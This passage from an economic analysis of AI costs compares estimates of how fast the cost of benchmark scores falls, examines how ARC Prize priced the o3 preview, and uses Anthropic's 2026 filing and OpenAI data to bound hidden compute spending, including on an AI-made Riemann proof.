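| Cost frontier, AIME | 11.7-fold | 91% | 2.46 | 3.4 months |
| Cost frontier, GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 81% | 1.67 | 5.0 months |
| Cost frontier, SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 79% | 1.54 | 5.4 months |
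| Algorithmic part of the frontier estimates | 3-fold | 67% | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| List price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | 40% | 0.51 | 16 months |
| List price per token of existing models | 1.07-fold | 7% | 0.07 | 10 years |

### Why the rates disagree

The two studies that found faster declines track the cheapest models at a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers all models on sale. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) likewise notes that Epoch AI's figures do not measure an average price. When Gundlach and colleagues included models off the cost frontier, their estimates dropped from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond, from 11.7-fold to 7.0-fold on AIME, and from 4.7-fold to 1.6-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

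This is probably not the main reason, though. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell only 1.6-fold a year. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3-fold a year.

Which models are counted as the market seems to make more difference. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found a quality-adjusted fall of sevenfold a year, or 22-fold after weighting each model by the tokens customers used. These estimates come from a single marketplace and a simpler version of the index, but the falls are as fast as those in the benchmark studies. The main index may fall slowly partly because it gives every listing equal weight, regardless of usage.

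A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more overall, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens.

Counting tokens could make the measured trend faster or slower. Gundlach and colleagues argue that their estimates are lower than earlier ones partly because they count tokens, and newer models tend to use more of them. But a newer model can often reach an old score with fewer tokens, for example at a lower reasoning setting. Roodman's method captures those savings because it searches across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. If a new model's tokens cost half as much and it uses only a tenth as many to score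 75%, the cost of that score falls 20-fold while the token price falls twofold. Savings from using fewer tokens could explain much of the gap between thirteenfold and 1.7-fold.

Zhu's data are not enough to test that explanation. The study includes an index of the price per completed task, but its token counts date from the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Three versions of the index gave yearly changes in the log price of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, none distinguishable from zero. Zhu reported a finding about prices per task in the first version of the paper but withdrew it in the November revision.

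The studies also cover different periods. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the token price of reaching a given score fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they had been observed for the shortest time. Gundlach and colleagues' data begin later and miss the first years of the market.

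Zhu's window begins later still, and the index moves in jumps. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting the window a month later lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, which was the headline rate in the paper's first version. Zhu dropped August because its prices came from a different source from the other months' prices, and the 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero.

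Leaked test questions may distort all of these estimates, because a model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training will score above its real ability. Zhu's capability scale depends on ten older benchmarks that link early models to recent ones. Of the nine that Zhu could test, six gave different results for newer and older models of the same estimated capability, as would happen if questions had leaked. Models from different years also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that questions leaked.

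Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two scales. It did slow the index, by an amount that depends on how Zhu handled the uncertainty in each model's capability:

| Treatment of uncertainty in capability | All ten benchmarks | Six suspect ones removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws of plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (1.7-fold) | 0.34 (1.4-fold) |
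| Statistical correction | 0.75 (2.1-fold) | 0.35 (1.4-fold) |
| No correction | 0.89 (2.4-fold) | 0.38 (1.5-fold) |

The index slows because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order. With no correction, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost 2.7 times as much on the original scale, but only 1.6 times as much on the reduced one. The models on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations on either scale, so the same improvement is worth much less on the reduced scale. The method Zhu chose in advance gives a slowdown of 0.17, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The other two methods give clear slowdowns of 0.40 and 0.51.

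Leaks would also exaggerate the fall in the cost of a fixed score, because a cheap new model that has memorised some answers can reach 75% without the ability that 75% used to require. Gundlach and colleagues do not correct for this.

### How much progress came with higher spending?

Gundlach and colleagues also examined how much of the rise in scores accompanied rising costs. They fitted two regressions to the same models. One predicts the logit of the score from the date alone, and the other adds the logarithm of the cost. If the yearly gain is smaller in the second regression, some of the apparent progress came with higher spending. The table gives the results for models on the cost frontier.

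| Benchmark | Yearly gain, ignoring cost | Yearly gain at fixed cost | Gain per tenfold rise in cost | Implied yearly growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 12-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 1.9-fold |
| AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 1.8-fold |

A score of 50% on GPQA Diamond would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. Holding cost fixed removes 48% of the yearly gain, so about half of the progress on this benchmark is associated with higher spending. The share is 19% for SWE-bench Verified and 15% for AIME.

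The last column follows from the others. In a pair of regressions like this, the drop in the yearly gain equals the gain per tenfold rise in cost multiplied by the number of tenfold rises a year. For GPQA Diamond, this gives (1.30 − 0.68) / 0.57, or 1.09 tenfold rises a year, so costs grew about 12-fold a year. On the other two benchmarks, costs only roughly doubled each year. Each tenfold rise in cost went with a larger gain there than on GPQA Diamond, so the share is small because costs grew slowly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts and does not directly make a model more expensive to run.

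These are associations, and expensive models may be better for reasons other than their running cost. The result also depends on the sample. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, the yearly gain was 1.00 whether or not the regression included cost. Among the five that set records on AIME, including cost raised the yearly gain from 2.5 to 3.3. Such small samples are weak evidence, but they do not support the idea that half of the progress in record scores came from spending.

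The paper also compares how fast record scores rose with how fast scores on the cost frontier rose at a fixed cost. Record scores rose 48% faster on GPQA Diamond, 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on AIME. The GPQA Diamond figure, which is different from the 48% above, means that progress at fixed cost was about two-thirds as fast as progress in record scores.

The second regression implies that the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score falls 16-fold a year, while the direct regression on the same 53 data points gave 5.3-fold. In the second regression, a year of progress adds 0.68 at fixed cost and a tenfold cut in cost subtracts 0.57, so the cost of a fixed score falls by 0.68 / 0.57 = 1.19 powers of ten a year. The two estimates differ because models scatter around the fitted trend, and with such scatter, predicting cost from score gives a slower fall than predicting score from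 cost. The true rate probably lies between the two.

The same calculation gives 29-fold a year for AIME and 17-fold for SWE-bench Verified, compared with direct estimates of 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold. The usual range of five- to tenfold is therefore at the low end of these estimates. The choice of which variable to predict may explain why this study's results differ from Epoch AI's thirteenfold.

### Why record scores keep getting more expensive

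Gundlach and colleagues found the 3- to 18-fold yearly rise in the cost of record scores on these same three benchmarks. The benchmarks' questions do not change, so larger tasks cannot explain the rise. Newer benchmarks can be expensive to run. *GardenBench* (2026), which proposes a cheap daily test of language models, cites $26,000 to run GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its most efficient reasoning setting.

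The regressions give a rough estimate of how much extra spending a new record requires. On GPQA Diamond, the record rose by 1.00 a year on the logit scale, while scores at fixed cost rose by 0.68. The other 0.32 had to come from higher spending. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 0.57, so the cost of setting the record would rise by a factor of 10^(0.32/0.57), or about 3.6, each year. This is close to the bottom of the range that Gundlach and colleagues observed. The same calculation gives less than a doubling each year on the other two benchmarks, so the models that set records there probably cost more than a typical frontier model would have for the same score.

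Record scores become more expensive whenever developers raise them faster than progress at a fixed cost allows. Buyers who keep their spending flat still get better results, but may fall further behind the record. Gundlach and colleagues plotted the best GPQA Diamond score available below several price limits and found slower progress under the lower limits. The limits made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

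### Which rate can a forecaster use?

The rate depends on how high the score is. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that developers may have found more ways to cut the cost of strong models, for example by training smaller models to imitate them.

But the top band is also the newest, and a score's age seems to affect how fast its cost falls. Roodman and Bye find that when a model first reaches a score, the cost of that score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The 31-fold rate may therefore partly reflect how new those scores are, in which case it will slow as they age.

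Extending the early rate would greatly overstate how far the cost falls. If the rate slows evenly on a log scale from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold a year over two years, the cost falls about 350-fold in total. At a constant 75-fold a year, it would fall about 5,600-fold.

For a score that a model has only just reached, a forecaster can reasonably assume a fast fall in cost that slows in this way. For a score that is two or more years old, a fall of about fivefold a year is a better starting point. A company that buys tokens from many ordinary models has more reason to use Zhu's range of 1.4- to 2.4-fold, although Zhu warns that a rate from such a short and uneven period can't be used to forecast later months. The choice of rate can move a forecast date by many years, since a thousandfold cut in cost takes 2.7 years at thirteenfold a year and 13.5 years at 1.7-fold.

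None of these rates can predict when a model will first reach a new score, because each series of costs begins only once a model has reached that score. Before then, there may be no price at which any model could reach it. Epoch AI notes in its reply to Ord that more reinforcement learning lets models perform tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question. At a gain of 0.57 in log-odds for each tenfold rise in cost, a score of 95% would have cost about 1,700 times as much, or around $520 a question. But that slope comes from comparing different models. The model that scored 75% might have levelled off at 80% however much anyone spent on it, and the cost of scoring 75% would still have fallen 725-fold later.

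## How close is a published cost per task to the real cost of the run?

The published cost per task for a model sold to the public is usually close to what a customer would pay without discounts, though it may be well above what the provider spends. If the model is unreleased, the published cost may be little more than a guess. ARC Prize has priced the same OpenAI runs at three different rates, the highest ten times the lowest.

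These errors matter less if they change every cost on a chart by the same factor, because the slope of the curve is still right. If the factor grows with the budget, the slope is wrong, and so is any forecast that extends the curve.

### The o3 preview at three prices

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. On 100 unpublished puzzles, the preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation.

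ARC Prize also reported that the smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger run 5.7 billion, or 335,000 and 57 million per puzzle. The model used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the larger run used more tokens because the model made more attempts, not because it reasoned for longer on each one. Ord (2025) calculates that the model wrote about 43 million words per puzzle in the larger run, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

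OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize needed a substitute price. ARC Prize's original post gave a cost of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, which took 111 million tokens, or about $60 per million tokens. It gave no dollar figure for the 1,024-sample runs. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to a rate ten times higher, the price of o1-pro, which was then OpenAI's most expensive model. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop thought this rate was closer to o3's true cost because of how much computation o3 used, according to BusinessGhana. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro.

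The table applies each rate to the same token counts.

| Date of price | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize's page now lists $26 and $4,560, the December 2025 prices for runs made a year earlier. Press reports rounded the larger run's cost to $3,000 before the March revision and $30,000 after it. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the next set of puzzles, gives $200 and $20,000. The $20,000 figure is too low for the o1-pro rate, at which 57 million tokens cost $34,200.

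OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so none of these rates was its actual price. If o1-pro's high price covered extra computation that did not appear in a customer's token count, applying that rate to the preview also counted some work twice, because the preview's token count already included every attempt.

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so the choice of rate changes how the smaller run compares with them. It cost four times as much as a person at the first rate, 40 times as much at the second and about five times as much at the third. At the o1-pro rate, it would have cost $20,100 in total, above the $10,000 limit under which it had qualified for the public leaderboard.

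The rate also affected how o3 compared with its predecessor, o1. Ord first thought that o3 was well above o1's trend, but after the March revision found it barely above. The December 2025 rate brings o3's costs back to within a third of their original level. If o1's points haven't changed, most of the gap that Ord first saw has returned.

### The slope survives some errors

The preview gained 11.8 points from 172 times the computation. The base-10 logarithm of 172 is 2.24, so the score rose about 5.3 points for each tenfold increase in computation (11.8 / 2.24). If that trend held, ten more points would take 78 times the computation, or about $360,000 per puzzle at the December 2025 rate.

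With only 100 puzzles, this slope is uncertain. Even if the larger run solved every puzzle the smaller one did, the standard error of the gain would be about 3.2 points, which makes the slope 5.3 plus or minus 1.4. If each run solved some puzzles the other missed, the error is larger.

The price makes no difference to the slope, because the larger run costs about 170 times as much as the smaller one at every rate in the table. In general, suppose the score follows a + b log₁₀(c), where c is the true cost, and that every published cost is k times too high. Replacing c with the published cost C divided by k gives

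score = (a − b log₁₀ k) + b log₁₀ C

If every cost is off by the same factor k, the slope b is unchanged and the whole line moves sideways by log₁₀ k. For the o3 preview, a tenfold error in every cost changes the predicted score at a given budget by only 5.3 points, but it changes the predicted cost of a given score tenfold.

If the relative error in the published cost varies with the budget, the measured slope is wrong. Suppose the published cost C is proportional to c^g, where c is the real cost. If g is above 1, expensive runs are overstated by a larger factor than cheap ones. The measured slope is then b/g instead of b, and a forecaster will underestimate what extra money buys. If g is below 1, the measured slope is too steep. A scaling exponent fitted to a time horizon changes in the same way, from α to α/g.

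ARC Prize's results for the 400 public puzzles are an example. The score rose from 82.8% to 91.5% as the listed cost rose from $167 to $1,900 per puzzle, a slope of 8.2 points for each tenfold increase in cost. But the two costs use different token prices. The cheaper run's total, $66,772 for 111 million tokens, still uses the o1-pro rate of about $600 per million, while the more expensive run's total uses $80. At $80 per million for both, the cheaper run costs $22 per puzzle and the slope falls to 4.5 points.

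Even that figure is uncertain. The larger public run used 9.5 billion tokens, 86 times as many as the smaller one, but ARC Prize describes the difference in computation as 172-fold. If 172 is right for the public puzzles, their slope is 3.9.

### What the same puzzles cost now

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview and scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and said the released version offered less computation per task. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the released version scored under 3% at both settings, for $1.22 and $2.52 per task.

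By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had passed the preview's best score, with 90.5% at $11.64 per task. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, ARC Prize called this an efficiency improvement of about 390 times in a year. That ratio depends on the stand-in price used for the preview: it is 290 times at the original $60 rate and 2,900 times at the o1-pro rate.

DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, an open-weight model from July 2026, scored 89.0% at two cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. That cost is 228,000-fold lower than the cost of the preview's larger run 19 months earlier, a fall of roughly 2,000-fold a year. It is about 1,300-fold lower than the cost of the smaller run, a fall of around 90-fold a year. The comparison with the smaller run is a better guide to falling prices, even though the new model scored 13 points higher than that run, because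 OpenAI inflated the larger run's cost by making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

ARC Prize acknowledges that its unpublished puzzles may leak to some extent as it sends them to more providers, so either comparison may overstate the fall. The benchmark also has little room left to measure improvement. ARC Prize's *Results* shows GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon all at 98.5% in November 2026.

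### What separates list price from cost

Under its written testing policy, ARC Prize now calculates costs from public retail prices per token and ignores the provider's margins and internal costs. It tests each configuration once, without averaging over runs, and caps a run at $10,000, or $100 per puzzle on a set of 100. Its leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than this cap, so a curve can end even though the model could run at a higher cost. ARC Prize also counts missing answers as wrong.

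These rules make models easier to compare as products, but the published figure still differs from the cost of the computation for several reasons. The first is the provider's margin. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 to produce them, a task listed at $5 costs the provider $2. A lower margin can also look like technical progress. OpenAI charged $600 per million tokens for o1-pro and $80 for o3-pro, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that drop came from cheaper computation. Anthropic's accounts give some evidence of how large margins are.

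Cached input can matter just as much for agents. An agent typically sends the model its whole record of the task at every turn, and providers usually charge much less for text that the model has recently processed. In the earlier example of a $1.30 task, reading cost 80 cents and writing cost 50. If nine-tenths of the reading is repeated text billed at a tenth of the normal price, the task costs 65 cents.

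The error from ignoring the discount grows with the length of the run. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its record each turn and rereads the whole record. It reads 110,000 tokens over 10 turns and 10.1 million over 100. Ignoring the discount overstates the cost of reading 3.8-fold for the short run and 8.5-fold for the long one. If the long run scores 20 points higher and we count only the cost of reading, the slope is 10.2 points per tenfold increase in cost at full price and 12.4 at the discounted price.

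Many evaluators publish only the total number of tokens, without separating input from output, as METR did in the data behind the reply to Ord. At the prices Willison gives for GPT-6 Astra, a million tokens could cost from $10, if all were input, to $50, if all were output. This uncertainty is smaller for ARC-AGI-1, where the puzzles are short and most of the tokens are output from the model's reasoning.

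The price may also come from someone other than the developer. In the reply to Ord on METR's tasks, the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from a reseller that charged twice Anthropic's own price. When the creator of an open model does not offer access to it, ARC Prize uses another host, and the published cost depends on which host it picks. One leaderboard entry still has provisional costs that use the price of Gemini 3 Pro as a stand-in.

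A published cost can be too low if it leaves out failed attempts. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at its high reasoning setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 unpublished puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones, and ARC Prize kept the result off the leaderboard. If the 63 unanswered puzzles used as many tokens each as the 37 answered ones, a cost based only on the answers received would cover little more than a third of the computation. ARC Prize sees such failures more often at higher reasoning levels, so this error, like the one from caching, can grow with the budget. It has the opposite effect, making expensive runs look too cheap and the curve too steep.

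Even when a run finishes, the average cost per puzzle doesn't show how much each additional solution cost. The larger o3 run cost $453,320 more than the smaller one at the December 2025 rate and solved about 12 more puzzles, so each additional solution cost about $38,000. The larger run's average cost was about $5,200 per solved puzzle.

Evaluators can also make a model look expensive by running it far past its plateau. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives four results for Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-1:

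| Reasoning setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 |

The last half-point raised the cost per task from 91 cents to $2.33. A chart with only the top score would show the higher cost and leave out the cheaper run that did almost as well. The o3 preview may also have reached a point between six and 1,024 samples where more spending added little to its score, but ARC Prize did not publish any results in that range.

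A run with more reasoning can cost less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a newer benchmark of interactive games whose rules an agent has to discover by acting. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with no reasoning and 62.7% for $26,098 with the most reasoning. With a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for preserving earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. All of these runs went over the $10,000 cap. The $26,098 was the real price of that run, but a customer using OpenAI's features would have needed to spend about $7,300 less.

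### How to narrow the gap

The simplest remedy is to report token counts as well as dollars, with separate counts for input, cached input and output tokens. Anyone can then recalculate the cost when prices change. The o3 figures above could be corrected only because ARC Prize published its token totals.

Dollar costs are still necessary because a token from one model may take far more computation than a token from another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its Intelligence Index but cost $3.26 and $7.63 per task. Their list prices are the same, so the difference must come from how many tokens they use or how those tokens divide between input and output. Astra used fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but cost about 60% more per task because each token was more expensive. A chart of tokens alone would therefore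 have made Astra look cheaper than Sol.

Open-weight models are useful for checking profit margins, as they were for Gundlach and colleagues, because competition among hosts should keep prices close to cost. If several hosts charge about the same for a model over many months, that price is probably not far above the cost of running it. A single host's price is weaker evidence, since a company may sell at a loss to win customers.

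This method estimates the cost of reaching a score more reliably than the cost of running a particular closed model. DeepSeek's two-cent result shows that scoring 89% on ARC-AGI-1 need not be expensive, but we can't infer from it what OpenAI spends to run GPT-5.2 Pro, which may be much larger and may make several attempts before answering.

When the cost is uncertain, an evaluator can give a range. The $1.30 task above costs 65 cents with the cache discount, and if the provider's own costs are half its prices, the computation costs about 33 cents, so the range is fourfold. At the o3 preview's slope, a fourfold error in cost is equivalent to 3.2 points of score. A company deciding whether to automate the task would care more about the fourfold difference in cost than about the score.

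An evaluator should also state whether the uncertainty in cost applies to all the runs together or to each one separately. Switching between the three rates for the o3 preview changes the cost of both runs by the same factor, so the slope remains 5.3. If the smaller run's cost were right and the larger run's were ten times too high, the larger run would really have cost only 17 times as much as the smaller one, and the slope would be 9.6.

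## How much do developers spend that public figures do not show?

Anthropic spends nearly three times as much on computing for its own purposes, mostly research, as on running its Claude models for customers. Its published accounts include only the total, not how much went toward each result. When a developer announces a record without disclosing the cost, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it was thousands of dollars or hundreds of millions, a range too wide to place the record on a cost-per-task curve.

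### What outsiders cannot see

A model that customers cannot buy has no list price, and often only its developer knows how many tokens it used. ARC Prize could at least count the tokens that OpenAI's o3 preview used, because it ran the tests itself. When a developer runs an unreleased model on a problem the developer chose, outsiders have neither a price nor a token count.

Public figures can also leave out failed attempts. If a run costs $10,000 and works one time in 20, the average cost per success is $200,000, but the developer can truthfully report $10,000 for the successful run. Similarly, a developer that tries 500 open problems at $10,000 each and announces the five it solves has spent $1 million per solution. Someone who wants a particular problem solved can't count on either $10,000 or $1 million being enough.

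Developers may also have paid for part of a result during training. A model trained on thousands of similar problems may need few tokens for the next one. How much of that training to count depends on the question. If it cost $100 million, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each of a billion later tasks, but the full $100 million to the cost of a theorem that was the only reason for the training. Developers don't publish how much computation each training task received, so outsiders can't calculate how much to add. They also can't tell how far a run went beyond the budgets used in training.

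Staff use is also hard to price, because its cost depends on whether the company is short of chips. The company pays only for the chips, electricity and cloud services that its employees use, which may cost far less than the list price. But if chips are short, staff use also means lost sales, so the list price may be a fair measure of the cost, even though no one pays it.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

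Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, became public on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, or about $49 million a day, and had revenue of $16.286 billion over the same period.

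Serving customers took under a third of Anthropic's compute spending, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $2.4 billion as the cost of the tokens Anthropic served to customers, which would be 27% of the total. The remaining $6.5 billion, or $36 million a day, is a reasonable estimate of what Anthropic spent on research and other internal computing.

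Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development. This can't be for computing alone, because it is larger than the whole compute expense. It probably includes researchers' pay. A forecaster who treated all of it as computing would overstate research computing by about half.

Spending also grew rapidly, which the daily average does not show. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) gives nearly $10 billion for the third. Daily spending therefore rose from $37 million to $62 million to almost $109 million within nine months. An outsider estimating what Anthropic could have spent on something in November should start from the third-quarter figure rather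 than the $49 million average.

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much a customer's bill differs from the developer's cost. In the first half of 2026, the company spent about 15 cents on serving tokens for each dollar of revenue. Kahn reports that its total cost of serving tokens had risen 135% in a year, so it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or about 88 cents for each dollar of that period's $1.163 billion revenue. These are averages over many models, discounts and subscriptions, so they may not hold for a single run, and Anthropic may book the computing for unpaid use elsewhere. Still, no fixed ratio can turn list prices into developers' costs for both years.

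Before the prospectus came out, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate a breakdown of Anthropic's spending. Reported revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and a reported gross margin of 40% imply that serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Reported spending on training was $4.1 billion. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI used the documents from their share sales.

| Company and period | Research computing | Other computing | Research share |
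|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 73% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The filing gives a partial check on the press-based estimate. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's compute expense was $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. If Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for the year is right, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, or $2.2 billion a quarter. That fits between the first half's $1.2 billion a quarter and the $3.3 billion that followed.

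OpenAI had not published a prospectus of this kind, so estimates of its spending rest on weaker evidence. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts showing that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and that close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Microsoft's share would be up to $17 billion, or $47 million a day, though some of it may have paid for things other than compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day.

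Another approach is to estimate spending from hardware. OpenAI disclosed the electric power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, those chips would cost about $82 million a day. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI can give only a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other AI products. At the same rental price, DeepMind's computing would cost between $48 million and $120 million a day.

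### What OpenAI's researchers use

Company totals do not show how much one researcher or one project consumes. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, at list prices, and the user at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every working day of human labour, up from less than one before June.

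OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data cover most but not all agent use. The dollar figures also leave out human help, although over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention from the researcher.

In October, Epoch AI estimated how fast this use was growing. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* used breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at one or more dates. This method suits a series that speeds up suddenly, but its estimate of the latest rate depends on the short period after the last break. According to Willison, OpenAI's chart shows the median at about $50 a day in April, $150 in June, slightly more in early July, and $600 by late August. The median therefore doubled every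 five or six weeks on average from April, and faster than that from early July.

Token counts give a similar rate without relying on prices. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher produced more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, which is also a doubling every five or six weeks. Willison guesses that the jump in late July, the fastest growth in the series, came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, which outsiders could not yet buy.

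The total is harder to estimate because it depends much more on heavy users than on the median user. Suppose daily spending per researcher follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail, with a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000. The mean is then about $3,800, more than six times the median, and the top tenth of users account for almost three-quarters of the total. Assuming a round 1,000 researchers, they would use about $3.8 million a day at list prices, under 3% of OpenAI's $137 million a day. On these assumptions, most of the hidden spending goes to training and experiments rather than to agents writing code.

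This comparison also limits how long monthly doubling can last. Starting from $3.8 million a day, agent use would equal OpenAI's whole compute bill in about five months, or about eight if the tokens cost OpenAI only 15 cents per list-price dollar, as Anthropic's do on average. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but that growth would add only about a month to either figure. So the trend has to slow by about spring 2027, unless tokens become much cheaper to produce.

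### Bounding the cost of the Riemann proof

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of what an outsider can work out about a single result. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was made with AI and runs to 17 million lines of proof code, but the computation used to produce it has not been disclosed.

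The code gives a lower bound on spending. If a model wrote every line once, at an average of ten tokens per line, it produced 170 million tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million tokens, that would cost $8,500. At twenty tokens per line, it would cost $17,000. If the developer's own cost is 15 cents per list-price dollar, the ten-token version would cost it about $1,300. The bound would be lower still if a cheaper model wrote the code or ordinary software generated some of the lines.

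This price excludes nearly everything that makes a theorem hard to prove. The table adds those factors back one at a time, using multipliers that are guesses.

| What the estimate includes | Multiplier | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|
| The final code, written once | | $8,500 |
| Rewriting each line until it passes the checker | 10 | $85,000 |
| Reasoning before writing | 10 | $850,000 |
| Rereading earlier work | 3 | $2.6 million |
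| Whole approaches that failed | 10 | $26 million |

None of these multipliers is extravagant, yet together they raise the cost 3,000-fold.

The o3 preview's token counts offer a rough check. The answer to an ARC puzzle takes at most about 1,000 tokens to write down, but the preview used 335,000 per puzzle in the smaller run and 57 million in the larger one. Pricing only the answers would have understated the cost by a factor of at least 335 in the smaller run and 57,000 in the larger. The same multipliers would put the cost of the Riemann proof between $2.8 million and $480 million. The larger multiplier is probably too high for a proof of this length, because much of the work in a formal proof is writing out the steps, whereas a puzzle's answer is much shorter than the reasoning needed to find it.

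An outsider can use a leading developer's whole compute bill as an upper bound on the cost of the proof. At Anthropic's rate of $49 million a day in the first half of 2026, a month of work could have cost at most $1.5 billion, even if every chip the company paid for had worked on the proof. The limit is $3.3 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate and $4.1 billion at OpenAI's planned rate for 2026. Without an assumption about the project's length, which is also unknown, the limit for a company of Anthropic's size is everything it spent on computing that year, about $19 billion by the end of September.

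Even for a one-month project at $49 million a day, the upper bound is about 170,000 times the lower one. That range is still narrow enough to establish that the proof needed no more computing than one large company could buy in a year, so there is no need to suppose a secret national programme. The $26 million estimate is not implausible either. It equals about half a day of Anthropic's bill if the computing was bought at list price, or about two hours if it was bought at 15 cents on the dollar. A developer could have spent that much without any visible effect on its accounts.

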